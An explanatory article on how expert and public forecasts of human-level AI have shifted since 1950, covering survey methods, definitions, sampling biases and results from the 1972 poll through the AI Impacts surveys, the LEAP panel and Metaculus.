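# How expert and public expectations about AI progress have changed, and how they can be reconstructed

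## What counts as an expectation about AI, and which records of it survive

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to make computers do things for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or diagnosing an illness. An expectation about AI is a belief about what such systems will be able to do, and when. Researchers have published such beliefs since at least 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote that by about 2000 people would find it hard to tell a computer's answers from a person's. These beliefs have since changed, at times quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from the middle of the century towards the near term in only five years.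 AGI is a loose name for AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work. Measuring such changes over a longer period requires evidence of what people believed at the time, which is plentiful for the last twenty years and patchy before that.

### Expectation, attention, attitude and hype

An expectation about AI names an event and a date, such as "By 1985 a program will translate novels as well as a human translator." Attention is the amount of talk about AI, whatever its content, as in "The paper ran 400 articles on AI this year, twice last year's number." Attitude is whether people welcome AI, as in "I don't want a machine marking my daughter's exams." Hype is a promise made for effect, usually to raise money or draw an audience, such as "Buy now, because within two years our software will replace every clerk in the country."

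These four can change independently. A person may expect capable machines soon and dread them. Newspaper coverage may double because of a lawsuit or a film without changing when anyone expects such machines to arrive. The difference matters because attention is the easiest of the four to measure. Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023), in *Technology hypes*, describe how scholars compare waves of excitement by counting newspaper articles, social media posts, citations or patent applications over time. Such counts show when people talked about a technology, but not whether they thought it was ten years away or a hundred.

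Hype is harder to separate out, and scholars define it differently. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) borrows the definition "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance". *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines it more broadly, as any claim about AI without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, which could include an honest guess. For Bareis and colleagues, the word also implies that attention and confidence rise and then fall, and it carries a suspicion that people are reacting inappropriately. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Belsunces Gonçalves, a sharp critic of the AGI companies, adds the idea of "deep hype", meaning promises of a transformed civilisation set so far ahead that nobody can check them in the present. But nobody can yet check a sincere forecast for 2060 either. A promoter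 and an earnest researcher may publish the same sentence, and a historian who reads it decades later can seldom establish which of them meant it. She can, however, note who spoke, to whom, and what the speaker stood to gain.

### Arrival dates and horizons

The arrival date is the calendar year in which a forecaster expects AI to have some stated capability. The horizon is the number of years from the forecast to that date. Suppose a group of researchers says in 1970 that human-level machines will arrive in 1990, and says in 1990 that they will arrive in 2010. The group has become more pessimistic as measured by the arrival date, which is now twenty years later, but its horizon is still twenty years.

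The horizon is the predicted arrival date minus the year of the forecast, so the change in the horizon equals the change in the predicted date minus the years that have passed. If a forecaster keeps predicting the same date, her horizon shrinks by one year every year.

Figures from the AI Impacts surveys show why it helps to keep both. The research group has surveyed machine learning researchers four times about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI also stands for human-level machine intelligence, the general term for AI that can do every task, or nearly every task, as well as people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the fourth survey, gives the median year in which respondents put the chance of HLMI at 50%. Each horizon is the median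 year minus the survey year.

| Year of survey | Median arrival date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 years |

The horizon fell by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed, and the other 19 came from the predicted date moving earlier. Twelve of those 19 years came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. From 2016 to 2022, the horizon shortened by eight years while the predicted date hardly moved.

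A single date also doesn't show how uncertain a forecast is. In the 2023 survey, the year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2047, but the year for a 10% chance was 2027 and for a 90% chance 2186, according to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list the group has kept up to date. Some older surveys asked people only to predict when human-level AI would come, without mentioning probability. Their answers may correspond to the 50% year, though AI Impacts cautions that nobody knows how respondents understood the request.

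### What is supposed to arrive

In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have done badly. It suggests this is because chess has an accepted scale of performance, while most forecasters have tried to predict general machine intelligence, which has none. "Beats the chess champion", "does any job" and "reaches human level" are different events. Someone in 1990 could reasonably have expected a chess victory within ten years and thought that a machine that could do any job was more than a century away.

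Even "human level" has been defined in several ways, and AI Impacts has collected the wordings. The 1972 poll asked about a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". The organisers of a survey at a 2009 conference on AGI defined it as passing the Turing test, which some people take to mean no more than holding a normal conversation. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". AI Impacts itself requires every task, adds the condition about cost, and tells respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Reviewers mix these definitions up. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their text and then checked it, at one point use Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe results from AI Impacts' survey, although "most professions" is a much lower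 bar than "every task".

AI Impacts' 2024 survey shows how much wording can matter. The median date for HLMI, which concerns tasks, was 2042, while the median date at which machines could take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. One would expect the dates to be close, since occupations consist of tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers do not know why the gap is so large, but think differences in definition and phrasing explain part of it. Until the gap is explained, a series of dates for tasks cannot be continued with dates for occupations.

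Forecasts of AI's capability are also separate from forecasts of its use. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a system with some ability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, gives it a 50% chance by 2034, and then gives a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. Under some definitions, AGI already exists. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers from October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI exists now. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions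 about the profession, but it does show that researchers disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### Who is heard

An elicited expectation is an answer to a question, as in a survey, so it comes only from people who were chosen to be asked and who replied. For its 2024 survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them. AI Impacts suspects that the sample has too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies publish less than they used to. This may well affect the result. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. If the two groups also differ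 in this way on arrival dates, a survey with too few company researchers will report later dates than the field as a whole expects.

Other samples probably err in the opposite direction. Several early surveys drew on conferences about AGI, and AI Impacts gives two reasons to expect optimism from their participants: people who think a project will succeed are the most likely to join it, and people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Self-selected audiences can differ even more from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that attendees at a Harvard event put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably severe at 50.5% on average, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. These figures concern danger rather than dates, and self-selection explains only part of the gap because the question wording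 and the year also differed.

A volunteered expectation is one that somebody chose to publish in an article, a speech or an interview, so the record favours people who had a platform and a view they thought worth printing. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* also lists the statistician Irving John Good, who in the same year foresaw an "ultraintelligent" machine by 2000. Colleagues who thought the question idle mostly wrote nothing about it. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about the 1950s, when a few prominent people were the most optimistic and others, including the mathematician Claude Shannon, were much more careful. The press then selects among the published views. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat,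 2022) asks why pessimistic stories of disruption have done so well in the media, which suggests that the press favours drama, whether optimistic or pessimistic, more than it favours hope. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that by 2018 AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI, though their quality was very uneven.

An inferred expectation is one that a researcher deduces from behaviour or prices, such as a company's spending on computers or the yield on long-term bonds. It reflects the views of people with money to commit. Sarma and colleagues regard investment as informative because investors lose money if they are wrong. But a buyer of shares doesn't specify a capability or a year, so an economist has to supply both with a model. The buyer may also be betting on what other buyers will do. Bareis and colleagues cite Kean Birch, who argues that a major force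 behind technological investment is the expectation that research assets will gain value, which is different from expecting the technology to work.

### Same question, different people

A repeated cross-section puts the same question to a new sample each time. AI Impacts' surveys are of this type, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes its questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The wording has to stay fixed for the answers to be comparable. A separate team ran a follow-up in 2019 but rewrote the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so much of its data can't be compared with the rest of the series, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) explains.

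The weakness of a repeated cross-section is the composition effect, a change in the average caused by a change in who is counted. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked several groups when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%. The median answer was 2061 among AI experts and 2039 among non-experts, who were mostly readers of an online article. If half the respondents to a yearly poll said 2061 and half said 2039, the average would be 2050. If three-quarters of the next year's respondents said 2039 and the rest said 2061, the average would fall to the middle of 2044. A journalist could then report that people expected HLMI more than five years sooner, even though nobody had changed their mind.

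Some of the twelve-year shift between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys could come from a wider sample. The group recruited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. The next survey used the same six venues, and the median still moved another five years earlier, so the wider sample cannot explain the whole trend.

A panel avoids most of this by asking the same people the same question over time. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and published its first results in November 2025. Researchers can use a panel to see which individuals revised their views and by how much. But members drop out, and if those who leave differ from those who stay, a composition effect returns. A panel that starts in 2025 also cannot recover what its members thought in 1995.

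### Seventy years of AI and the gaps in its record

AI got its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The expectations that survive from the years around it are ones people volunteered in papers, speeches and newspapers. In the 1970s governments cut funding, in Britain after a damning 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. One poll of experts survives from that decade, taken in 1972. In the 1980s companies sold expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, until that market shrank too. Company statements and analysts' reports survive from the boom alongside newspapers, but no expert survey of arrival dates is known. Historians call the lean periods "AI winters" and dispute their dates and depth. Surveys resumed in 2005 and became frequent from 2009. Deep learning, which trains layered networks of simple computing units on large amounts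 of data, took over much of the field after 2012, and AI Impacts began its repeated surveys in 2016. Language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, reached a mass public with ChatGPT in late 2022. The records since then include near-annual surveys, forecasting websites, a panel, and a vast number of company statements and market prices.

Of the 20 surveys on AI Impacts' list, 19 date from 2005 or later. The other is from 1972, and Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organisation, calls it "by far the earliest expert survey". There may have been an earlier poll, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that participants in the Dartmouth workshop answered questions about future progress. But they date the workshop to 1958 instead of 1956, and AI Impacts lists no such poll. It does list one from the workshop's fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, and the two may have been confused.

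Although that poll is limited, it gives reason to be wary of the printed predictions. Its median respondent expected human-level machines in fifty years, while Simon had predicted them in twenty. No comparable poll has been found for the years from 1973 to 2004, so the predictions printed in that period can't be checked in the same way.

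## Surveys and repeated forecasts by experts

In 1964, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of the RAND Corporation published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, for which they had asked panels of experts when they expected various inventions to appear. This was eight years before the first known poll on human-level machines. They used the Delphi method, which Helmer and others had devised at RAND. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, ask people with unusual answers for their reasons, and ask the questions again, usually for several rounds. This lets experts learn from one another without a famous or talkative colleague dominating the discussion.

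The automation panel's list of inventions included a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. That is much narrower than human-level intelligence, so the study cannot be the first entry in a series of predicted dates for human-level AI. Delphi answers also differ from poll answers because the experts see what the others think in each round. Their answers tend to converge, so close agreement at the end does not mean that they agreed at the beginning.

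### The 1972 poll

In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked how many years it would take for computers to show adult human-level intelligence. The possible answers were 5, 10, 20, 50 and more than 50 years. About 27% chose 20 years or less, 32% chose 50 years and 42% chose more than 50.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give slightly different figures. Their column is headed "Percentage" but adds up to only 62, so the numbers are probably counts of people, which would make the three shares 29%, 31% and 40%. In both versions the middle respondent chose 50 years, which is why the median is usually reported as 50 years.

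That median is imprecise because the poll offered no answer between 20 and 50 years. A researcher who expected human-level machines in 35 years had to choose one or the other. If "50" meant "more than 20 and up to 50", the true median could be any year from 1993 to 2022. Spreading the answers evenly across that range would put the median at about 42 years, or 2014, but nothing in the poll supports an even spread. The answer "more than 50" had no upper limit, so nobody can calculate an average either.

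### Small surveys from 2006 to 2013

When surveys resumed, their organisers mostly questioned people at conferences. At AI@50, the 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, the audience voted using wireless devices. The audience included every living participant of the original workshop and a group of graduate students. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them. One question asked when, at the earliest, machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 5% said within 10 years, 2% said 11 to 25 years, 11% said 26 to 50 years, 41% said more than 50 years and 41% said never.

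People at conferences on AGI were far more optimistic. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 participants at one such conference. Their estimates gave a 50% chance that an AI could pass a third-grade school exam by 2030, pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. Two years later Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at another conference when the chance of "human-level machine intelligence" would reach 50%, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress. The median answer was 2050, based on 35 replies (a response rate of 41%).

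These samples were tiny, and Müller and Bostrom tried to improve on them in 2012 and 2013 by asking four groups the same question. They asked for the years in which the probability of HLMI, under their "most human professions" definition, would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
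| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All four | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

The combined median of 2040, often quoted as the view of AI experts, is the same as the median of the AGI group, which supplied 42% of the replies. The other three groups had medians eight to ten years later. Müller and Bostrom had organised the conferences from which the first two groups were drawn, so the members of those groups knew who was writing to them. Those groups also had the highest response rates. The better figure for comparison with later surveys of machine learning researchers is 2050, although it is based on replies from only 29 of the most-cited authors and 26 Greek researchers.

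The mean answer was 2081, four decades later than the median, because respondents could enter any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates raised the mean. Seven people said the chance would never reach 50%. Müller and Bostrom left them out of both figures, which makes the group look slightly more optimistic than it was.

A 2016 survey again offered only coarse answers. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who doubted Müller and Bostrom's results, sent a question about when superintelligence would arrive to 193 Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Toby Walsh gives the results in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). None of the Fellows who replied expected it within 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. These answers may be less sceptical than they sound next to a median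 of 2050, because that year was 34 years away and somebody who expected superintelligence then would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace has led all four AI Impacts surveys. Her team wrote to everyone who had published at one or more leading machine learning venues in the previous year or so, a much larger and better-defined group than any conference audience. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes the first survey, which went to the 1,634 researchers who had published at two 2015 conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the second and third. The fourth took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

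The table below gives the year in which the chance of each event reaches 50%. HLMI follows AI Impacts' own definition, which covers every task. Full automation of labour means that people could build machines to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | HLMI horizon | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
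| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 years | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 | 56 years |

Publications give the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as either 2059 or 2060 because the figure was revised. AI Impacts first reported 2059. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) changed it to 2060 in the January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explaining in a footnote that they had altered some code and cleaned the data better. Portfolio still uses 2059 in its account of the fourth survey. The fall between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is therefore 12 or 13 years, depending on the version. The 2016 survey's date for full automation has also shifted slightly from the one in the first paper, which put it 122 years ahead, in 2138.

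People often call these dates medians, but they do not come from lining up the respondents and picking the middle one. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace's team fits a smooth curve to the three points, using a family of curves called gamma distributions, so that every respondent has a probability for every year. It then averages the curves:

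F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI arriving by year t, and n is the number of respondents. The published date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. If three researchers give HLMI a 70%, a 50% and a 15% chance of arriving by 2045, the middle researcher's 50% date is 2045. But the average probability of arrival by then is 45%, so the published date would be later.

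Other methods give slightly different results from the same answers. In their 2022 paper *Forecasting AI Progress*, Baobao Zhang and colleagues took the median of the curves' parameters and got 2058 for the 2016 survey instead of 2061. They also note that a gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it cannot represent somebody who thinks that HLMI may never arrive. Differences of two or three years between surveys therefore mean little. The drop after 2022 is much larger, and Grace and colleagues found it statistically significant among respondents who had received the same form of the question.

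Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation became 28 years later. In the 2023 survey both dates moved much earlier, although the year for a 10% chance of HLMI moved only from 2029 to 2027. Researchers made only small changes to most of their forecasts for individual tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 tasks with the 2016 survey, and the forecasts for 15 of them had moved later.

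### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

In all four surveys, the forecast date for full automation was more than half a century later than the one for HLMI. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the gap, but differences between the two sets of questions might contribute to it. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. Considering these hard cases first may have made full automation seem more difficult. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. In the preprint, Grace and colleagues add that some people may not have thought about physical work until they read the word "occupation", or may have forecast when machines would be adopted despite the instruction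 to ignore adoption.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities ("In how many years will the chance be 50%?"), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). The two forms are logically equivalent, but in 2023 the horizon for HLMI was 17 years (2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years (2057) with fixed years. The earlier surveys had the same pattern, and Zhang and colleagues found it again in 2019. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

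Any single date from these surveys is hard to defend, because it depends on how the question is asked. A newspaper that reports "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" could have reported 2040, 2057 or 2116 from the same survey. Changes over time are more reliable, because AI Impacts has kept the mix of questions nearly constant. If one wording always adds ten years, it adds them to both surveys and doesn't affect the difference between them. Even the longer horizon in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined horizon of 2022. The change from 2016 to 2022 is less clear, since one wording showed almost no change and the other showed growing pessimism.

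A third way of asking gave an even earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, for instance, the other half should take another ten. The median result in 2023 was 19 years. This method assumes progress at a constant speed, although 60% of respondents thought progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time there.

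### Who replied

Critics of expert surveys say that people who are excited or worried about AI may be more likely to respond. Sarma and colleagues list this as a known weakness of the method and note that such surveys may include too many optimists. Response rates were 10% to 21%, so the people who did not answer could in principle have very different views.

Grace published AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which answers criticisms of the survey, before she released the 2024 results, because she thought misunderstandings had led people to underrate it. According to the 2023 paper, her team tried to reduce self-selection by paying respondents, which attracts people with no special interest in the subject, and by saying little in the invitations about what the survey would ask. Most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would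 become smarter than people, and 10.3% had thought extensively about its social effects. These figures should have been much higher if the survey had mainly attracted people with strong views on AI's future. The response rate was also ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations.

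These checks make a severe bias unlikely, but they can't rule out a moderate one. Researchers can compare the age or country of people who replied with those of people who didn't, but they don't know what the people who didn't reply think about HLMI. In 2023, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did, so a change in how many of them reply could shift the overall date without anyone changing their mind. Zhang and colleagues found that people who replied to their survey were more likely to work at universities and had published less influential work than those who didn't.

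In 2023 the survey expanded from two venues to six. About 58% of that year's respondents had published at one of the original two, and their answers closely resembled those of the whole sample. The expansion was the most obvious change in the sample's composition, but it therefore explains little of the fall in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

### Asking the same researchers again

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues turned part of the 2016 sample into a small panel. They wrote to all 352 respondents and gave them the original definition of HLMI. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's 2016 answers. Between 2016 and 2019, the group's date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 (46 years away) to 2076 (57 years away).

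With only 49 people, the 14-year change was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance. Still, the result does not support the idea that researchers were becoming more optimistic in the late 2010s. Those who replied a second time were less likely to have studied in Asia than those who did not reply (14% compared with 29%). This may have made the group's forecast dates later in both years, but it cannot explain the change between them, because the same 49 people answered each time.

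Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had papers at the two conferences in 2018. They contacted 2,652, received 524 replies and used 296 of them. For this group they changed the definition, asking when machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The resulting forecast was 2060. The 2016 survey, calculated the same way, gave 2058 for the stricter "every task". An easier goal should have produced an earlier date if expectations had stayed the same, so the similar dates do not prove that opinion was stable.

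Forecasts for some tasks did move earlier. The new sample gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2034, whereas the 2016 sample had put that date at 2059. Zhang and colleagues suggest that improved language models caused the change. Researchers in 2019 could therefore see quick progress in writing without expecting human-level machines any sooner. The study ended before the large shift between 2022 and 2023, and there is no comparable group of returning respondents to show how much individuals changed their minds in that year.

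### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to track such changes from now on. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and people in the technology industry. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in past forecasting competitions.

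The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts about AGI that the panel made in April and May 2026. The institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Asked to assume that this would happen and give a date, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

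It would be wrong to shorten this to "experts give AGI a 50% chance by 2050". The date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying the two medians gives a rough overall probability:

chance of AGI by 2050 ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The year with an overall 50% chance must therefore be later than 2050. This is approximate, because the median probability and the median date may come from different experts.

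The panel's date is eight years later than the one from AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, but this does not show that experts became more pessimistic, because the two surveys differ in whom and what they asked. LEAP includes economists, leaves out physical work, requires AI to beat very good professionals, and counts this as achieved only when a majority of the panel agrees. A looser definition and a different sample can produce much earlier dates. The Cybernews poll of October 2026, reported by Playtech, defined AGI as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Besides the 22% who thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median falls in this last group, between 2029 and 2031, about twenty years earlier than the panel's. More than half of the researchers in the poll thought that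 AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

The panel also forecasts events whose outcomes will soon be clear. One question uses a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI would succeed in 80% of its attempts at tasks that take eight hours or more. The median superforecaster gave the same chance for 2028. For the end of 2026, the experts expected 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5, compared with a best result of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added a result for a new Anthropic model, Mythos, on 8 May, before the survey closed, so later respondents could have had information that earlier ones lacked.

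Individual panel members differ widely, so the median can be far from what many of them expect. In 2025 the institute asked how likely AI was to solve, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower.

### The dispute over the "rapid" scenario

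The panel's first report also caused an argument about what a percentage meant. The institute had described possible worlds in 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would, that year, choose each one as the closest to reality. It reported that experts gave the scenario with rapid AI progress a probability of 23%. A blogger who writes as titotal objected that the institute had not asked for this probability.

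An expected share can be very different from a probability. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario in 2030 and 77% will choose something slower. She expects a share of 23% but thinks there is no chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid. Another expert might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose the rapid scenario and a 77% chance that nobody will. His expected share and his probability are both 23%. Since both experts would give 23% as the expected share, their answers alone do not distinguish them.

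The word "closest" is also a problem because a panel member may choose the rapid scenario when the others fit even worse, even if many of the events in it have not happened. The institute accepted the criticism. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panel members will choose the scenario as the best match, and that it "matches some of these claims". The data did not change, but quoting the original version as a 23% chance of rapid progress is wrong, because the experts were not asked for that probability.

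The AGI question also depends on the panel's future opinion. It avoids the first problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree, but the answers still combine beliefs about when the technology will arrive and when the panel will agree that it has. For example, an expert may expect the technology in 2040 but also expect her colleagues to argue about it until 2050.

### Forecasts that people can revise at any time

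Surveys record opinion on a few dates, often years apart. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a forecast and change it at any time, and the site continuously publishes a combined result. Grace and colleagues give the Metaculus median year for AGI as 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. The expected time until AGI fell by ten years, from 16 to 6. Eight of those years came from the forecast date moving earlier and two from the passage of time. AI Impacts' respondents moved in the same direction between October 2023 and December 2024, but by only five years.

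Metaculus users choose to take part, and many are not AI researchers. New users can join after a striking product launch, while others stop updating old forecasts. Movements in the aggregate forecast therefore mix changes of mind with changes in who is actively forecasting, much as repeated surveys of different people do. The great advantage of Metaculus is its frequent updates, which help show when expectations changed.

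The same review includes forecasts from smaller groups and individuals. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a median of 2043, and in 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave 2040. Both dates are much earlier than 2060, the date from AI Impacts' survey in the same period. Forecasts from explicit models varied far more. One that compares the computing power used to train AI with estimates for the brain gave 2052, one based on copying a human brain in software gave 2064, and one that counts the scientific insights still needed gave a date after 3000. Some of these forecasts are for AGI, while others are for AI that transforms the economy, which it could do without being AGI.

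Forecasters who publish their reasoning sometimes move their dates later as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. In November 2025 he wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he would now say "around 2030". He added that his own estimate had already been later than 2027 when the scenario appeared. His revision shows that expectations have not always moved closer since ChatGPT. A scenario describes one possible course of events, so its dates can differ from its author's median forecast.

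### How accurate the experts have been

Most of these forecasts are for dates that have not yet passed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2022. It did not arrive, but an event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this single miss is almost no evidence about their skill. The 1972 poll is old enough for a partial check. Nearly 60% of those who answered chose 50 years or less, which was too early, since no computer had adult human intelligence in 2022. The rest chose more than 50 years and have not been wrong so far.

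Grace and colleagues doubt that their respondents are good forecasters, because knowing how to build AI is different from knowing how to predict it. They note that the average of many poor guesses can still be quite accurate, as errors in opposite directions cancel out. But averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If the form of a question leads nearly everybody to give a later date, a larger sample will not correct the average. Wording can have extreme effects when people have little to base a number on. In one study that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost a factor of a million depending on how the researchers asked.

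Short-term forecasts with clear outcomes give better evidence. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts on AI and other dangers made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The institute reviewed the tournament's forecasts later that year and found that the superforecasters had given an AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold there by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

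Both groups expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred, and the people with the best general forecasting records were further off than the specialists. Most respondents in 1972 made the opposite error. However, an Olympiad medal is a narrow goal with a clear test, and a person can badly underestimate progress towards it while being right, or even too optimistic, about when machines will be able to do every job.

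## Surveys of the public

A 1963 survey in the United States measured public attitudes toward the electronic computer, nine years before Donald Michie polled his fellow computer scientists. In an analysis of the answers published in 1970, Robert Lee found two independent beliefs, one that computers were useful tools that benefited mankind and the other that they were awesome machines that could think. Knowing that someone held one of these beliefs was little help in guessing whether they held the other.

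In the early polls, the belief that machines could think is the closest thing to an expectation about AI, but it was about the computers of the time. Someone who believed in 1963 that computers could think had no reason to predict when they would start. Pollsters still have this problem, because a large minority of the public believes that human-level AI already exists.

### Polls about jobs and liking

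For decades after 1963, pollsters mostly asked whether people liked computers and whether they feared for their jobs. In 1965 Louis Harris and Associates asked Americans if they felt threatened by automation at work. According to Marist Poll, 8% said yes and more than three in four said automation wouldn't make a difference. Most Americans believed that computers were making life better, according to *Public Believes Computers Make Life Better But Expresses Major Concerns* (1972) in the journal *Computer*. In another Harris poll, described in The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, 60% said that computers had improved the quality of life, while slightly more than half thought computers threatened privacy.

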